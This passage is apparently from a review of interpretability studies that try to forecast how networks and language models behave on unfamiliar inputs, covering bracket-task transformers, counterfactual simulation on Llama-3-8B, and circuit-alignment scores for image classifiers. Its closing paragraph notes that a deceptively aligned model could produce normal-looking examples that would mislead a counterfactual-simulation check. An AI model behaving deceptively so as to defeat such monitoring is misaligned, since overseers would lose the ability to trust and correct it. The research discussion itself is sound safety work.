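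The tracking heads also helped to explain why networks with identical settings scored differently. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could move a network's score on the ambiguous strings by more than 90 percentage points. In every group of deeper networks whose scores varied widely, the median network without a tracking head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one.

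However, the five attention statistics predicted about as well as the tracking heads, even though they involve no idea of nesting. This is good evidence that attention on familiar strings carries information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones, but weaker evidence that a person has to understand the attention pattern to use it. Understanding does make it possible to predict without fitting, because the tracking-head rule follows from thinking about the task, whereas the statistics are useful only after a predictor has been fitted to many networks whose behaviour is known.

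### When disabling attention strengthens the rule

If tracking heads carried out the nesting rule, disabling them should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking but leaves the rest of the network intact. Networks whose heads detected violations in the ambiguous strings then rejected fewer of those strings, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Sign-matching heads were therefore more common in networks that followed the nesting rule, even though they made each network that had them less likely to follow it.

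The result held when the team disabled one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. They suggest that the heads could be a side effect of learning to check nesting, or could be useful on familiar strings but malfunction on unfamiliar ones. Weight decay made sign-matching heads more common, so they are unlikely to be leftovers like the first-symbol circuit.

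The string ")(()" suggests how the malfunction could happen. An ambiguous string has equal totals, so its last bracket is never a violation, and a sign-matching head always attends to the positions that look fine. Here it would attend to the last three brackets and largely ignore the first, the only one that breaks the nesting rule, whereas equal attention would give the first bracket a quarter of the total. This fault would do little harm in training, because every training string with a violation also has unequal totals and the network can reject it for that reason.

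The reversal is less surprising because it depends on how the team sorted the heads. It appeared when they sorted by behaviour on the ambiguous strings. When they sorted by behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the forecast, disabling attention tended to weaken nesting for both types. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on ambiguous ones, and the familiar strings alone could not have shown which heads would switch.

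In the same experiment, equalising the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the ambiguous ones. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. If larger models are similar, then finding that ablating a component makes no difference in ordinary tests is only weak evidence that the component will not matter in unusual situations.

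### The same forecast for English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, on Qin and colleagues' question-formation task. The networks differed essentially only in their seeds, and all were perfect on familiar sentences. The team looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, placed more than 0.2 of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network produced its question.

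Such heads appeared in 59 of the 79 networks. Of those 59 networks, 76% mostly used the grammatical rule on sentences where it gives a different result from moving the first auxiliary, and 85% of all the networks that did so had the heads. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks mostly used the grammatical rule, so predicting that every network would use it would have been right 67% of the time. Predicting from the heads would have been right about 72% of the time. The AUC-ROC was 0.76, so the heads help predict which rule a network uses, but much less than one might hope from the 96% in the bracket task.

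The way the task is constructed may explain this. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would look the same as one that finds the main clause, though only the second would suggest that the model uses grammar. The familiar bracket strings are more revealing because a model that only counts brackets doesn't need to track violations. An internal pattern on familiar data can distinguish two rules only if the rules produce different patterns there, which underspecified data do not guarantee.

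Disabling these heads changed the networks' average use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads therefore predict use of the rule without supporting or suppressing it. Li and colleagues present the reversal in the bracket task as proof that such reversals can happen, not as a general law.

### Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

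Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be correct after the wording or setting of a prompt changed. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights.

Their methods use causal variables, which are the intermediate results in a simple account of how the model solves a task. If a prompt asks whether an item costs between two amounts, the account might have two variables: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The answer is yes if both are true. To find a variable in the model, the team searches for a few directions in the model's internal activity that encode it. They test these directions by copying the activity along them from one prompt into another.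 For example, if the first prompt's price is above the upper limit, copying the second variable should change the model's answer to the other prompt from "yes" to "no".

The first method, counterfactual simulation, uses this copying to check new answers without the experimenter needing to know the right ones. Suppose a model normally names a city's country correctly, and it answers "Peru" to an oddly worded prompt. The experimenter copies the country variable from that prompt into ten ordinary prompts about other cities, all of which the model had answered correctly. If nine of them now produce "Peru", the score is 0.9, and the original answer probably came through the usual mechanism. If only two do, something else in the odd prompt probably produced the answer, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

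Value probing takes less computation because it needs no copying once the variable has been found. A simple classifier learns to read the variable's value, such as "Peru" or "Japan", from the model's activity on ordinary prompts. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. A low score means the activity does not clearly match any value. It might fall between two of them, for example.

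The team used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways.

| Task | Causal variables | Changes to the prompt, with the model's accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Position of that name | Chinese names (98 to 83); new wording (98 to 71) |
| Say whether a price lies in a range | Whether the price passes each limit | New currency sign (96 to 91); typing errors (96 to 80) |
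| Name the country of a city | The country | Another language (90 to 86); examples from one country (90 to 78) |
| Answer exam questions from the MMLU benchmark | Position of the chosen option | New option labels (65 to 60); a misleading extra option (65 to 55) |
| Refuse to identify Harry Potter passages, as instructed | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97 to 96); new wording (97 to 92) |

For each change, the test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation did best under eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. The main alternative that needed little compute was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer.

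An extra experiment on the city task shows when it helps to examine the model's internal structure. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city in another. Some choices of country misled the model more than others.

| Country of the two examples | Model's accuracy (%) | AUC-ROC from the model's confidence | AUC-ROC from counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
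| Vietnam | 89 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85 | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72 | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Accuracy barely changed on examples from Vietnam, and there confidence worked as well as the internal method while needing much less computation. On examples from Suriname, confidence became much less useful, while the internal method remained almost as useful as before. The bracket networks showed a similar pattern. The predictor that needed less computation did better in familiar settings but failed in an unfamiliar one.

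To get these results, researchers must already know roughly how the model solves the task and have a set of prompts that it answers correctly. The advantage shrank when they knew less about how the model solves the task. The MMLU questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for picking an option from a list. They acknowledge that causal methods did not outperform confidence there. The method for locating variables also assumes that a few straight directions represent them, which isn't true of everything a language model represents.

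The word "shift" also means something weaker here than in the bracket task. Huang and colleagues define it relative to the prompts on which they located the mechanism, because nobody outside Meta can check the model's training data, which very probably included Chinese names and typing errors. Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the new prompt and examining its internal activity as it answers. It is therefore useful for monitoring a model in operation, but it cannot warn a developer before release about a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

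### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

The most ambitious claim is that one can rank networks by how well they will do on a new kind of image without any examples of it. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a robust classifier should use much the same circuits to recognise dogs in photographs and in cartoons, but different circuits for dogs and horses.

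They extract a circuit for each class in each style of image, in the form of a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose links show how the computation flows between them. A graph kernel, a formula that scores how alike two graphs are, then gives a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of circuits from two styles. If there are c classes and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in the other, the circuit alignment score is

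score = (1/c) × Σ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) × Σ Sᵢⱼ, where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose the dog circuits in photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.7, while the two comparisons of a dog circuit with a horse circuit give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes between styles or if the circuits of different classes become more alike.

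Banerjee and colleagues computed the score for 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. The main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. The team trained each classifier on three styles and measured its accuracy on the fourth. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For three common measures of similarity between representations, the correlation with accuracy was lower, at 0.58 for CKA and 0.23 and 0.14 for the other two.

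That comparison makes the new score look better than it should. According to the description of the experiment, the team computed the three rival measures on numerical summaries of the extracted circuits, whereas researchers normally apply them directly to a network's activity. A more useful comparison is with each classifier's accuracy on held-back images of the styles it was trained on, which any developer can measure. The table gives rank correlations for PACS and two larger datasets, with the circuit score computed using three different graph kernels.

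| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit score, treelet kernel | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Circuit score, optimal-transport kernel | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Circuit score, random-walk kernel | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on familiar styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

With the random-walk kernel, the circuit score is hardly better than ordinary accuracy. The main result depends on the treelet kernel, which Banerjee and colleagues made the default because it separated same-class from different-class circuits most clearly. With that kernel the gain is substantial, though it may be less useful in practice than the correlations suggest. To find the best classifier for cartoons, a developer would have had to evaluate the top five candidates ranked by circuit score, or the top seven ranked by accuracy on familiar styles.

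Some of the correlation may come from differences between training methods. Classifiers trained in the standard way had low scores and low accuracy, while those trained with a method designed to find cues that work in every style had high scores and high accuracy. Predictions based only on training method and architecture might also have done well, as predictions based on the settings did for the bracket networks, but the paper does not include them in its comparison. The score's correlation with accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.95 among classifiers of a single architecture, which is evidence in its favour.

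The paper's claim that the score predicts generalisation "from weights alone" is too strong, because extracting the circuits also required labelled images from the familiar styles. The team inserted small extra modules into a pretrained network, trained them on these images, and traced the parts involved in each class. The main experiment used no data from the new style, as the paper claims, because it compared circuits only between familiar styles. However, this comparison requires labelled images in at least two styles. With a single style, the score can only compare a set of circuits with itself, and the correlation on PACS and the other datasets fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52.

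### What the theorem about the score assumes

The paper also includes a proof that the ranking becomes more reliable as one samples more styles of image. For two classifiers whose scores differ by m on average, with a variance of σ² between styles, the chance that M sampled styles put them in the wrong order is at most

σ² / (M × m²)

If the average difference is 0.1 and its standard deviation between styles is also 0.1, the three styles left in PACS after one is held out give a limit of one in three, which is a weak guarantee. The theorem also requires that the sampled and future styles come from the same distribution, which developers cannot check for a kind of image they have never seen.

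The theorem is about the order of the scores, so to draw a conclusion about accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a classifier with higher average accuracy across styles always has a higher average score. They prove something like this only for a classifier that is perfect in every style, and otherwise rely on their measurements. A correlation of 0.88 supports the assumption as an approximation. The exceptions were mostly pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy, though sampling so few styles would produce some exceptions even if the assumption were exactly true.

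The team also tested the score by using an image generator to turn paintings gradually into photographs while keeping the content the same. The score between the paintings and the altered images fell steadily for all four architectures. So the score responds to the size of a shift, but the test doesn't show that a given fall in the score means a given loss of accuracy.

### Whether a forecast needs a cause

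Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answer can reliably indicate what it will do. Li and colleagues argue that a sign can be useful without being a cause. They point out that geneticists have linked red hair to how well painkillers work, and a doctor could use that link even though hair colour does not affect the drug. In the philosophy of science, this is an instrumentalist position, which judges a theory by its predictions and not by whether the things it describes are real.

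The price task gives some support to both sides. Two classifiers were trained to recognise correct answers, one from activity at the last word of the prompt and the other from activity at the causal variables. Both had an AUC-ROC of 0.955. After the currency sign changed, the first fell to 0.627 and the second to 0.693. Using the causal variables helped a little, but the classifier still lost most of its predictive value. Counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. It seems more robust because it tests whether the mechanism still works, while the classifiers depend on a correlation between activity and correctness that can change with the prompt.

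Causal effects on a model's answer are not enough to predict whether it is correct either. Huang and colleagues found parts of the model's early layers where copying a variable changed the answer as expected, but these parts predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly, so the error must arise later. If so, a good predictor of failure has to be close to the step that fails.

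The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of forecast. The bracket study compares many networks trained on the same data. Whatever leads a network to learn nesting apparently also tends to give it tracking heads, and this correlation is enough to forecast how another network will behave if it comes from a similar population. The link weakens as the population changes, as the drop in AUC-ROC from 0.85 to 0.73 for unseen settings shows. A developer with one very large model has no such population from which to learn which internal patterns accompany which behaviour. The developer's forecast would have to rely more on an explanation of how the model works.

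*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of a counting task, provides an example. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers inspected attention patterns, predicted a specific way the model would fail, and confirmed the prediction by constructing a "visual illusion", an input designed to cause that failure. This is close to the evidence needed to make the case for interpretability, because the researchers used their explanation to choose which new input to try. But it is a single success, and we would need to know how many similar predictions turned out to be wrong to judge how reliable they are.

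Causal explanations can also fail on new data, and sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case. Researchers use the features these tools extract to explain a model's behaviour and to steer it. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. They also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Smith and colleagues (2025) as evidence that features with a causal effect on one kind of data may not have that effect on another. The Smith study is from the Google DeepMind team that gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

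Two recent surveys treat such problems as general. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe poor performance under distribution shift as the field's characteristic limitation. They add that an autoencoder may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for, in which case it can't be used to control the corresponding behaviour. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. An explanation that passed every causal test on ordinary data could produce such confidence.

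### Behavioural tests and larger models

Testing a bracket network on a few ambiguous strings would show which rule it favours more directly than examining its attention heads would. Internal evidence is valuable only when testers cannot produce the relevant inputs or do not know what they are.

None of the three main studies recreates that situation. Li and colleagues looked for tracking heads because they already knew that nesting was one of the two candidate rules. Huang and colleagues relied on mechanisms that earlier researchers had worked out, and chose prompt changes that they had seen lower the model's accuracy. Researchers can use the circuit score without suspecting a particular failure, but it predicts only how accurate a classifier will be compared with others. Researchers found the one unexpected rule, the first-symbol rule, by looking at the networks' answers to ambiguous strings,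 and their search of the attention heads did not predict it.

Size is the other large gap. The bracket networks have at most about 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to larger models, where a single attention head plays a smaller part and nobody knows the candidate rules in advance. Huang and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to a model with 13 billion weights, but only on familiar prompts. It reached an AUC-ROC of 0.877, compared with 0.649 for confidence. They did not run it on a model with 70 billion weights because that would have taken too much computing. That model's confidence alone reached 0.898 on the same task, so it is unclear how much the internal method would have added.

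The forecasts also concern short tasks with a known right answer or a choice between known rules, and none deals with deceptive alignment. Detecting deceptive alignment by counterfactual simulation would require a causal account of how the model behaves well, and examples in which it was known to behave well for the intended reason. A deceptively aligned model would produce examples that looked just like these, and the experimenter would then check new behaviour against the wrong mechanism.
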